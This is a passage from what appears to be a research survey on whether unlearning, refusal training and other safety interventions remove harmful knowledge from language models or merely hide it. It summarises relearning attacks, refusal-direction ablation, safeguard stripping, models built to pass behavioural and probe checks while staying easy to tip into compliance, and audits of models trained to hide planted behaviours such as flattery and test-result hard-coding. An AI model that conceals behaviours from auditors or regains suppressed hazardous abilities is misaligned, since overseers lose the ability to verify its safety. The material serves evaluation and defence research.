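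The most useful prompts come in matched pairs, like the questions about a road trip and a fishing trip. The two versions should be equally provocative and differ only in how closely they resemble the original harmful data. To choose the cues, the developer can list the topics, layout, system prompts, language and tools that set that data apart. For inoculation prompting, the list should also include the inoculation prompt, paraphrases of it and prompts with the opposite meaning.

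Each pair should go to the model before the intervention, the model after it, and a control model trained on harmless data of the same form. The effect of the cue that comes from the harmful data is then

(treated model's rate with the cue − its rate without) − (control model's rate with the cue − its rate without).

In the classroom experiment, this is about 7 points, because both of the control model's rates were near zero. If the cue had also raised the control model's rate by 5 points, only about 2 points would be due to the harmful data. Also testing an irrelevant cue of similar length would help show whether the resemblance matters or whether any unusual prompt would have the same effect.

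To judge the intervention, the developer compares the rate of harmful outputs before and after it, separately for questions with and without the cue. If the rate falls from 20% to 0% without the cue but only from 65% to 60% with it, the intervention has mostly taught the model to behave well when the cue is absent. A fall from 65% to 1% with the cue would be much better evidence that the model's general tendencies have changed, although other cues might still trigger harmful outputs.

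The results also need a breakdown by question. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes emergent misalignment as broad but uneven across questions, and the classroom results were also uneven. In one test, GPT-4.1's average rate was 8.0%, but it was 30.4% on a question about gender roles and close to zero on most of the others. Without the three questions with the highest rates, the eight-question test would have found almost nothing.

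Averages can hide opposite trends on individual questions. As the share of insecure code in the mixture grew, GPT-4o's average rate under the coding prompt rose steadily, but on some questions the rate peaked at a moderate share and then fell. Dubiński and colleagues trained extra models to check this, and the confidence intervals for the highest and lowest points did not overlap. A developer who removed some of the bad data could therefore lower the average rate while raising the rate on some questions.

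Matched pairs work only if the tester can guess the cue. An outside evaluator who has never seen the training data is unlikely to guess a cue such as fishing trips. Developers can search the data for unusual formats and topics, but they may not know which parts are harmful. Dubiński and colleagues suggest making the default tests as broad as possible, or using automated tools to look for unintended behaviour linked to the structure of the training data. They doubt that broader tests would reliably catch an unknown cue, and searching every possible context may not be practical.

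## Does the behaviour return when the weights are changed?

In a relearning test, the tester trains the treated model a little further and checks whether the harmful behaviour returns. The tester does not have to guess which cue will bring the behaviour back, as they would if they used only prompts. If a small amount of training restores much of the behaviour, and that training could not have taught it, most of it was still in the weights. Researchers have mainly used these tests on unlearning, where developers make the strongest claims of removal.

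### Old knowledge or new knowledge?

The main objection is that retraining may teach the model the material again. If a developer makes a model forget a chemistry textbook and a tester then retrains it on the same textbook, a good score is weak evidence that it had kept the knowledge, because a model that had never seen the book would also improve. Older tests often measured how much retraining a model needed before its score recovered. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that these tests had no reliable baseline, since nobody knew how much retraining a model would need if the knowledge were gone.

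To check whether retraining recovers the unlearned facts or teaches them anew, the tester can split them into two groups. The developer first makes the model unlearn a set of facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the dates of unrelated events. The tester then retrains the model on some of these facts and asks it about the others. Knowing that one event happened in 1931 doesn't help to date another, so a large improvement on the other dates must come from information already in the weights. Presumably the retraining undoes a general tendency to withhold facts of this kind.

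This approach rests on a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has really lost that fact, its weights should be the same, apart from random variation, as they would have been if the true date were 1949. Deeb and Roger write this as

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0,

where *Y* is the correct answer, θ is the original weights, *U*(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In practice they estimate it from the model's accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining.

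Here is an invented example. A model answers 70% of a set of four-choice questions correctly before unlearning and 30% afterwards. After retraining on other facts from the unlearned set, it answers 62% correctly. The share of the loss that returned is

(62 − 30)/(70 − 30) = 80%.

A control model that never knew the facts gets the same retraining and scores 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The retraining therefore taught almost nothing about the test questions, and most of the supposedly lost knowledge must have survived. If the control had scored 45%, either the facts would not have been independent or the retraining would have taught a way to guess the answers. Only the 17 points between 45% and 62% would then be good evidence of surviving knowledge.

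### How much knowledge came back

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One made the unwanted text less likely, another trained the model on wrong answers, and the third, RMU, disrupted the model's activations on hazardous topics. The material to be unlearned included dates of twentieth-century events, academic subjects and questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For the main results, they used only models that kept at least 95% of their accuracy on other material.

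After retraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This is a ratio of two accuracies, so it doesn't mean that 88% of the lost knowledge returned. In the invented example, if the original model stayed at 70%, the ratio would be 62/70, or 89%, although only 80% of the lost accuracy returned. Guessing every answer would give a ratio of 25/70, or 36%, which is still far below 88%.

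Retraining restored much of the model's accuracy on the dates it was meant to forget, even when unlearning with RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25%. The need to protect the model's other knowledge therefore doesn't explain why the method failed.

Deeb and Roger checked the test itself using randomly generated birthdays for invented people. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after retraining, so learning some birthdays helped little in predicting others. They also taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning to only the second half, so the birthdays were certainly still in the model. Unlearning reduced its accuracy from 98% to 35%. Retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%, so the test recovered about three-quarters of a loss known to come from hiding the birthdays rather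 than removing them.

When the researchers unlearned the birthdays in the ordinary way, two of the three methods worked much better. Accuracy after retraining was less than 35% of the original model's, so it can't have been far above the 31.2% scored by the model that was never trained on the birthdays. Facts learned in fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts learned in the original training, though this was only one dataset. This makes controls harder to design, because it is easy to find a model that was never trained on some invented facts, but those facts may be a poor substitute for dangerous knowledge learned from the internet.

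### Retraining on harmless material

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested whether retraining on unrelated material could restore hazardous knowledge. They used Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, and the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. They scored whichever of the four answers the model gave the highest probability, so a plain refusal could not lower the score. The original model scored 64.4%. The researchers compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with DPO, which they used to train the model to refuse questions on the same topics. They then retrained each model on a handful of examples that did not overlap with the hazardous material.

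| Method | Before retraining | After retraining | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning) | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO (unlearning) | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

The refusal-trained model had the lowest score before retraining, although its training had only taught it to refuse. A low score on hazardous questions is therefore poor evidence that knowledge has been deleted, even if the test is designed to get around refusals. By this measure, RMU, which was meant to remove knowledge, was easier to reverse than ordinary refusal training. After retraining on more of the same harmless material, all three models recovered fully.

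In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) retrained unlearned models on harmless text loosely related to what the models had unlearned. For WMDP, this text was general background from public articles, which did not directly answer any test question. GPT-4 rated the models' written answers from 1 to 10. With one unlearning method, the average rating rose from 1.27 to 6.2 after retraining. In a version where unlearning changed only a small set of added weights, the original model scored 5.92. Three unlearned models scored between 1 and 1.67, and retraining raised their scores to between 5.08 and 5.2. Some of this improvement may just be better writing, because an unlearned model could produce near-gibberish and GPT-4 rated the quality of the whole answer.

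A simpler experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests how harmless text can have this effect. They trained a model on lists of first names in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony", and then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. Next they retrained it on passages that stopped at "Anthony". The model began to write "Mark" after "Anthony" again, although "Mark" never appeared in the retraining text. After the longest retraining, the model completed the pair in 100% of tests if each original list had contained it seven times, in 23% if three times, and in none if once. The unlearning had made both names less likely but left the association between them in place.

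Retraining also worked better when the text was more closely related to what had been unlearned. English women's names restored the pair in 20% of tests, and gibberish did so in 9%. In a separate test with the Harry Potter books, models were retrained on passages that didn't mention Hermione Granger. They could then name her in over 70% of cases when the unlearning had been light, but less often when it had gone further.

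The form of the question can also change the result. Hu and colleagues easily reversed RMU as measured by multiple-choice questions, but could not get the model to complete sentences with the lost information. The 92% recovery for RMU in the table also comes from multiple-choice questions. Recognising a correct answer is easier than producing one, so a test of dangerous knowledge should include the kind of answer an attacker would need.

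### Do newer methods do better?

Those experiments date from 2024, and unlearning methods have changed since then. *BLUR* (2025) repeated the test with harmless retraining data and found that scores rose for every method and dataset. They rose most with closely related text and only slightly with meaningless text. But Hu and colleagues had already studied the three methods it tested, so this is better evidence that the result holds across datasets than for new methods.

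*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) cites recent work that recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge with a single step of fine-tuning. The paper also compares 12 unlearning methods on four models. Methods that seemed to forget equally well could change the models internally in quite different ways, and some affected general text about as much as the targeted subject. Retraining might repair that general damage without restoring specific facts, so a tester should also measure performance on unrelated material.

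Some researchers now use the split-facts design to test their own methods. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) retrains on part of the unlearned set, tests on the rest, and reports the strongest recovery across several retraining runs. This is sensible because a weak attempt at retraining makes any unlearning method look good. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses the same design and compares methods whose accuracy is nearly equal before retraining. Without this matching, the gain from retraining can be misleading. If retraining raises one model from 30% to 62% and another from 45% to 64%, the second gains fewer points but is more accurate both before and after.

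*BLADE* (2026) reports that relearning weakened the effects of both its new unlearning method and a rival method. However, the retraining used the same data that the models were supposed to have forgotten, so some of the recovery may be new learning. The result is relevant to whether someone with that data could restore the model's knowledge, but it is weak evidence that the knowledge had survived unlearning.

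### Can retraining predict what prompts will reveal?

Tests that change a model's weights may be relevant even to developers of closed models, whose users usually can't change the weights. If retraining restores knowledge, a prompt that nobody has found yet might restore it too. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, using 65 models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They applied eight unlearning methods and saved several versions of the model from each. Then they compared five prompt-based attacks with six kinds of tampering, which change the weights or activations.

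The original model answered 70% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. These are the results for four of the methods, each represented by the version that best combined unlearning with general ability:

| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt-based attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
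| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting lowered the model's score by 44 points. Prompts raised it by only 2 points, but tampering with the weights recovered 40, so testing with prompts alone would have made the method look like an almost complete success. TAR, which is meant to resist retraining, held up better but badly damaged the model's ability to converse.

For each model, Che and colleagues also compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks with the best prompt-based attack. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge in 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a private prompt-based attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well in 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore usually gives a cautious upper estimate of what prompts might reveal, but prompts occasionally reveal more.

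There is weaker evidence that tampering with weights helps predict which models are most vulnerable to prompts. Results from pruning (deleting selected weights) and from fine-tuning on harmless text both correlated with the success of the ordinary prompt-based attacks and of the private one. Adding tampering results to a forecast based on prompts alone raised the correlation between predicted and actual worst-case success from 0.77 to 0.83, a useful but modest improvement. The 65 models also share one original model and come from only eight methods, so they are not independent cases.

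Some of the fine-tuning used biology papers from the material that the models had unlearned, so it may have taught them a little. But the retraining was very brief and the questions covered a wide range of biology, so new learning probably doesn't explain most of the recovery. For a closed model, such a recovery shows that the knowledge is still there, but not that an attacker could reach it without access to the weights.

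### Recovering an ability known to be hidden

A tester also needs to know how often retraining would miss an ability that the model has. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained a capable model to do its best when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full ability by retraining the model without using the password. The model's performance with the password showed how much ability there was to recover.

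The tasks were programming, mathematics, finding errors in programs, and multiple-choice questions. Retraining on a few good worked answers often restored most of the hidden ability in programming and mathematics, even on problems the retraining had not covered. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer gives much less information about the desired behaviour than a full solution. In the error-finding task, retraining on reference answers never reached the performance that the password unlocked.

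Retraining on some problems also unlocked the ability to solve others, including abilities that the researchers had locked with different passwords. This fits the idea that retraining reverses a general tendency to underperform. It also supports the split-facts test, which assumes that retraining on some facts unlocks others.

The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. When Greenblatt and colleagues retrained the model on a weaker model's answers, it did better than the weaker model but worse than it could with the password, however many examples it received. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers could often recover most of the remaining ability if the weaker examples were good enough to start from. A test might therefore fail to reveal a hidden ability that exceeds what any available expert can demonstrate, which would be a serious problem for evaluations of advanced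 scientific or cyber skills.

Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than models that hide abilities in other ways. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) reports that many methods worked on ordinary password-locked models. It also used circuit breaking, the technique that trains models to garble dangerous answers, to hide abilities more firmly. Prompting could still recover these abilities on multiple-choice questions, but steering the activations could not. A recovery method should therefore at least work on simple password locks, but success there doesn't guarantee that it would expose a better-hidden ability.

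### What happens when someone strips the refusals?

Refusal training mostly changes what a model is disposed to do, so retraining tests it in a different way. Examples of harmful compliance can teach a model to comply, whether or not an old tendency has survived. If harmful answers return after such training, the knowledge is still there and the safeguard is easy to reverse, but this doesn't prove that the original disposition was intact. A return after training on harmless data is better evidence of suppression, because the data contains no examples of the harmful behaviour. Kaplan's models, for instance, refused fewer harmful requests after training on correct medical advice.

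Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much danger refusals conceal in open-weight models. They first measured knowledge with WMDP, using the model's preferred answer so that refusals would not affect the result. They then measured how often the model complied with dangerous requests about biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Their estimate of effective dangerous capability is

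accuracy on WMDP × compliance rate.

The safety gap is how much this product changes when the model's safeguards are removed. Suppose a model answers 85% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests, for a product of about 0.04. If removing the safeguards raises compliance to 95% and leaves the model's knowledge unchanged, the product rises to about 0.81, so the safety gap is about 0.77.

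Before their safeguards were removed, most of the Llama 3 models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests. Afterwards they complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy on the biology questions, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest. The gap in scores between the original and modified models therefore grew with model size, as it did in the Qwen 2.5 family. Tests with the safeguards in place would not have shown this growth, because most of the original models scored below 0.05 whatever their size.

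The product of accuracy and compliance is only a rough measure of danger. A model with no useful knowledge would score 0.25 if it answered every multiple-choice question at random and complied with every dangerous request. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model may also do worse on a real dangerous task than on the harmless questions used as a proxy for it. As with StrongREJECT's combined score, reporting the two parts separately helps. Compliance rose while accuracy barely changed, which is the strongest evidence that these safeguards had left the knowledge intact.

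How a tester removes a model's safeguards can also affect the estimate. *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compared three methods on a Qwen and a Llama model: training the model to imitate harmful answers, training it with rewards, and editing its weights directly. After each, the models scored at least about 4.5 out of 5 for harmfulness. But imitation cut the Qwen model's score on a school mathematics test from 71.3% to 9.1%, while the other two methods left it at 69.4%. A tester who used only imitation could therefore underestimate what a harmful version of the model could do.

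The stripped models also differed in how they treated harmful requests. Those trained with rewards still identified such requests as violations and said that a safe assistant should refuse them. A prompt to consider safety before answering reduced their harmfulness scores from 4.99 to 1.53 for Qwen and from 4.98 to 2.56 for Llama, but barely affected the models trained by imitation. Models with equal rates of harmful output can therefore be damaged in quite different ways, and a repair that works for one may fail for another.

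### What does the speed of return show?

Fast recovery is strong evidence that knowledge survived unlearning only if a suitable control learns more slowly. Suppose an unlearned model reaches 60% accuracy after 100 retraining examples. If a control model that never had the knowledge needs 5,000 examples, the unlearned model probably kept much of it. If the control also needs only 100, the recovery is weak evidence, because a capable model may learn a new fact quickly when it already understands the surrounding subject.

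*UNO* (2025) made this kind of comparison with image generators, which are small enough to retrain from scratch without the unwanted images. On a collection of celebrity portraits, every unlearned model recovered the unwanted feature more readily than the retrained control did. The results differed sharply between datasets, so the portrait finding may not hold elsewhere, and each result came from a single run. Retraining a large language model from scratch to serve as a control is usually too expensive.

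Slow recovery is also hard to interpret. The tester may have retrained the model badly, and some methods make retraining difficult without deleting anything. Deeb and Roger add that their test could fail if each fact were hidden in a different place, because recovering some facts would not bring back the others. Their method also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which can't be divided into independent facts. For skills, comparing learning speeds may be the best test available, despite its problems.

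How quickly the behaviour returns matters for security even when the cause is unclear, because it affects how much work an attacker has to do. The data the attacker needs may matter more. If ordinary public text restores a model's dangerous knowledge, almost anyone with the weights can recover it. If recovery requires the original hazardous documents, the attacker must already have much of the information the developer tried to remove.

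## What can inspecting the model's internals show?

Retraining tests indirectly whether knowledge has survived, based on what the model recovers. A tester who has the weights can also look for the knowledge or tendency directly, in the activations or the components that produce them. This could in principle expose suppression that no test prompt reveals. But a model may contain a trace of a behaviour without ever showing it, and the behaviour may remain even if the tester finds no trace.

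### Early findings

The problem arose before chatbots, in language software that represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers learned from text. Words with similar uses get similar vectors, but the vectors also reflect stereotypes in the text. One well-known set completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Researchers therefore measured a word's gender bias by its position along the line between "she" and "he", and developed methods that greatly reduced this measure for words such as "nurse" that are not gendered by definition.

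Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that two of these methods mostly hid the bias. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The researchers took the 5,000 originally most biased words, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them, and used it to predict which gender each of the other 4,000 had leaned towards. It was right 88.9% of the time after the first method and 96.5% after the second, compared with over 98% for ordinary vectors and 50% for guessing. Less stereotyped words would presumably be harder to classify. Still, the methods reduced the official measure of bias far more than they reduced the information about gender.

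Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found something similar in a language model. They trained a small version of GPT-2 to prefer inoffensive text to toxic text, which lowered its average toxicity score on provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208. Before training, they had located components that made insults and swear words more likely. Training left these components almost unchanged, but many tiny changes elsewhere shifted the activations so that the components switched on less. When the researchers made just seven of them easier to switch on, the score rose to 0.458.

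*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) showed that this explanation was incomplete. It set only the toxic components of several untreated models to the activity levels seen after training. This produced between 2.5% and 24% of the full fall in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the improvement came from other changes. Lee and colleagues were right that the toxic components survived training. But restoring a behaviour by turning up a component doesn't prove that training suppressed the behaviour by turning that component down.

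### The refusal direction

Refusal can depend on a single direction in a model's activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They found the direction in each model by taking the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Erasing this direction from the activations made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a request to list the health benefits of yoga. The researchers didn't need any examples of harmful answers, so the knowledge in the harmful answers the models then gave must already have been in them.

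Later work suggests that refusal depends on more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. Safety refusals were more similar to one another than to refusals of tasks that the model couldn't do or that the user hadn't specified properly. Erasing directions also left other components of refusal in place. A developer who finds that one refusal direction has grown stronger after safety training therefore knows about only part of what produces refusals.

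### What a probe measures

A probe looks for a chosen property in a model's activations. To build a simple one, a tester collects activations from examples with known labels, such as harmful and harmless requests. The tester then fits a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score

*w* · *h* + *b*

is high when the activations *h* come from an example with the property, and low otherwise. If the score also separates new examples, the activations contain information about the property in a form that this kind of classifier can read. The result doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

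A probe can detect a property in a model's activations even if that property doesn't drive the behaviour being studied. A model must represent harm to refuse harmful requests selectively, so a probe for harm may work perfectly on a very safe model. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal even though the activations still marked the request as harmful. A probe for harmful requests would therefore have given much the same reading whether the model refused or complied.

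The same caution applies to unlearning. If a probe can detect that a question is about virology, the model still represents the topic, but it may no longer contain the answer. A probe is better evidence against deletion if it recovers the answers to questions that were not used to build it, and does so better than a similar probe on a model that never had the knowledge. Relearning tests should meet the same standard.

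A probe can also miss information that is in another layer, at another point in the text, or in a pattern too complicated for a simple classifier. For example, the first debiasing method for word vectors set each neutral word's position along the gender line to zero. A probe that read only that line would have found nothing, but a more flexible classifier still identified the words' gender associations almost 89% of the time. Probes for unstated evaluation awareness may fail for similar reasons.

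To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, a tester has to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes, as Arditi and colleagues did.

### Models that pass output tests and a probe

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, investigated how badly observing behaviour alone can mislead an evaluator. They built a second version of each of three open-weight models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. These versions, which they call dissociated models, refuse harmful requests in ordinary use but start to comply after a small change to their activations.

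The dissociated models looked at least as safe as the originals on direct harmful requests. The researchers also trained a probe on each original model to distinguish refusals from compliant answers, and applied it unchanged to the dissociated version. Its AUROC was almost exactly 1 on both. Earlier researchers had detected sleeper agents with simple probes, so this result could easily have reassured an evaluator.

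The versions responded differently when the researchers intervened. In the first test, the researchers used an algorithm to find, for each of 100 harmful requests, a small change to the activations in one middle layer. In a separate test, they retrained the models on harmful examples and counted the training steps each model took to comply with 80% of requests.

| Model | Direct requests: original → dissociated | With changed activations: original → dissociated | Steps to 80% compliance: original → dissociated |
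|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% → 0% | 3% → 54% | 10 → 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% → 0% | 9% → 86% | 17 → 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 13% → 5% | 48% → 82% | 25 → 5 |

Random changes of the same size led to compliance on at most 12% of requests, so the dissociated models were not simply sensitive to any change. They also broke down first when the retraining examples came from a source not used to build them. The researchers checked compliance only every five steps, so the dissociated models may have reached 80% compliance sooner than the table shows.

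In another test, the researchers copied activations from each dissociated model into the corresponding original model. The original models then complied with 17%, 55% and 43% of harmful requests, compared with 0%, 2% and 13% when they received their own activations back. The dissociated models' activations evidently contained much of what the original models needed to comply, even though the dissociated models themselves refused.

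Tests of outputs did detect some of the difference. The dissociated Llama model complied with 5 of 15 jailbreak prompts and the original with none. With so few prompts, this could be chance, and for Gemma the original complied more often. But an automated search for jailbreaks, run on 25 requests, succeeded on 52% of them with the dissociated Llama model and 16% with the original. A more thorough test of outputs could therefore have detected the difference for at least the Llama model.

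The probe covered activations from the models' answers. It might also have helped to probe the end of the prompt, just before the answer began, where the dissociated models' middle layers looked much more like those of an openly harmful model. However, the researchers could identify this pattern only because they had trained a harmful version of each model for comparison. An evaluator who received only the finished model would not know what to look for.

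Jiang and colleagues claim only that such models can exist. They built theirs deliberately and don't say that ordinary safety training produces them. They also examined five released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four had their safety training intact, and none of those four showed a large effect. The clearest effect was in Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 16 of 60 requests after a push in a harmful direction and 8 of 60 after a random push.

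This kind of test needs the original model for comparison. Even the ordinary Qwen 2.5 3B complied with 48% of requests under the targeted change, so a high rate in a treated model might have nothing to do with the treatment. As with retraining, the practical risk is greatest for open-weight models.

### Neurons that mask knowledge

Unlearning can also leave a model that looks safe from outside while much of the original machinery remains. *Erase or Hide?* estimated how much each neuron contributed to an answer that a model was supposed to have forgotten. For a neuron with activation *h* and an answer with probability *P*, the estimate is

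influence = *h* × ∂*P*/∂*h*.

The second term is how sensitive the answer's probability is to a small change in the neuron's activation. A positive influence raises that probability and a negative one lowers it. If unlearning had erased the knowledge, the positive influences should have shrunk. In Llama-3.2 3B, most of the widely used methods left the neurons that supported the answer largely in place and mainly increased the negative influences of other neurons.

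The model's intermediate layers also contained signs of this. The researchers checked whether each layer favoured the correct answer over a randomly chosen wrong one. A layer with no relevant knowledge should get about 50% right. After one common unlearning method, some of the later layers got only about 20%. A score that far below chance means that the layer still contains information about which answer is correct, because always picking the option it disfavoured would be right about 80% of the time.

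A modified method that discouraged the growth of negative influences brought these layers close to 50%. In a relearning test, retraining on a tenth of the forgotten facts raised accuracy on the rest from zero to 48% with the common method but to only 15% with the modified one. The formula gives only a local estimate, so it can't prove that a particular neuron stores a fact, but the retraining result supports the same conclusion without relying on the formula.

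### Recovery while features stay suppressed

Some developers try to control behaviour by fixing parts of a model's activations while it runs. To find the relevant parts, they can use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can often interpret these features, for instance as "refusal" or "biology". The description is never exact, so

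activation = features in the dictionary + remainder.

In the standard form of this intervention, the developer sets the chosen features to fixed values and leaves the rest unchanged. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) tested whether a suppressed behaviour could return while the chosen features stayed fixed in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*. For each prompt, they searched for a small additional change to the activations that would restore the original output without changing those features.

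The intervention changed 91 correct answers to WMDP biology questions into wrong ones, and the search restored 90 of the correct answers without measurably changing the fixed features. This may not mean the knowledge survived, because the researchers aimed the search at the correct answer, and the same procedure might have pushed a model that never knew the answer towards the right letter. Aiming the search at wrong answers as well would show how much the restored answers depend on what the model knows.

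They also tested refusals in Gemma-2B by holding refusal features at a high level, so that the model refused harmful requests it had previously answered. Only 24 of 520 AdvBench prompts met their strict conditions for the test. After the search, the model no longer refused 23 of the 24, but only 15 of its answers were close to the originals. On a HarmBench set, it no longer refused any of the 43 prompts, but only 19 answers were close to the originals. Some of the other answers were garbled or still partly refused, so the number of prompts no longer refused exaggerates the recovery.

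Most of the recovery came through the remainder, the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't describe. When Cui and colleagues applied only that part of the change, the model again stopped refusing 23 of the 24 requests. The part that acted through other features in the dictionary did so for only 2. Fixing more features didn't solve the problem. With 61 features fixed, the model stopped refusing all 64 of the requests that qualified. Only 8 of its answers were close to the originals, though, probably because such a broad intervention damaged the model's answers in general.

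Like other forms of steering, this intervention can only suppress a behaviour. The experiment also shows that a feature can strongly affect a behaviour even when the model has other ways to produce it. The samples were small, and the researchers don't claim that every intervention of this kind is reversible. A different dictionary, or an intervention trained to resist recovery, might do better.

### Testing auditors on planted behaviours

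Model organisms let researchers check a method for finding hidden behaviour against a known answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. The behaviours included constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other. This second stage resembles an intervention that hides a problem. It greatly reduced how often the models admitted to the behaviour, but all of them still showed it more than the original Llama did.

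The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool. These are some of the average success rates across all the models:

| What the auditor had besides chat | Success rate |
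|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion outside the chat format, with a helper that wrote varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Samples of the user's side of a conversation, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Control over how answers begin, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering of activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

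The three best tools didn't need access to the model's internals. Tools that did need it helped mainly on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Activation oracles and one form of steering helped most, while sparse autoencoders added little on average for any group. On models that had learned from conversations and received the same weaker training, success was about 34% with or without the tools. On models with the stronger training against confession, auditors who had the tools did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than auditors who could only chat.

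Access to internals did make a large difference in some cases. One group of models criticised AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. On an easy version, the auditor found this in 1 of 16 audits by chatting alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features related to AI governance. The auditor found it in 14 audits with activation oracles, but in 15 with two of the tools that worked only through prompts.

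Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No tool for inspecting internals helped the auditor find it. The auditor got a lead from a tool that made the model write the user's messages, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor followed this up and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits on the versions with weaker training against confession.

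Sheshadri and colleagues found that useful evidence often didn't lead to a correct guess. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. One of its sparse-autoencoder features represented the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but auditors went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, which misled the auditor.

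A more capable auditor might use the same tools better, so these results don't measure how much information the internals contain. The planted behaviours may also be easier to detect than ones that arise gradually in ordinary training, because narrow fine-tuning tends to leave recognisable traces. The study used only one original model for its main results, and the researchers had to filter the output of some tools heavily before an agent could use it.

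The success rates still give a rough idea of how much a clean audit is worth. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain behaviour has survived an intervention, and an auditor with this success rate doesn't find it. If the auditor never reports a behaviour that isn't there, the chance that it survived falls only to

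0.5 × 0.778/(0.5 × 0.778 + 0.5) ≈ 44%.

The best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest models, and at that rate the same calculation gives about 12%. A developer who reports a clean audit should therefore also report how often the same auditor finds planted behaviours that are similarly well hidden.

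## Which interventions come closest to removal, and when is suppression enough?

An audit that finds no harmful behaviour is only modestly reassuring, so it is more useful to rank interventions by the strongest attempt at reversal that each has withstood. For hazardous knowledge, the strongest attempt is usually long retraining. The intervention with the best record so far is applied before the model has learned anything.

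### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them without texts relevant to biological weapons. They flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords. The strictest filter dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. A gentler version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the last phase of training, which cut the share dropped in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

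The researchers measured what the models knew with WMDP's biology questions. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, they scored each answer separately so the model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version and showed no loss on unrelated subjects. Guessable questions may also have inflated some recoveries in other retraining studies, since retraining could teach a model to guess better.

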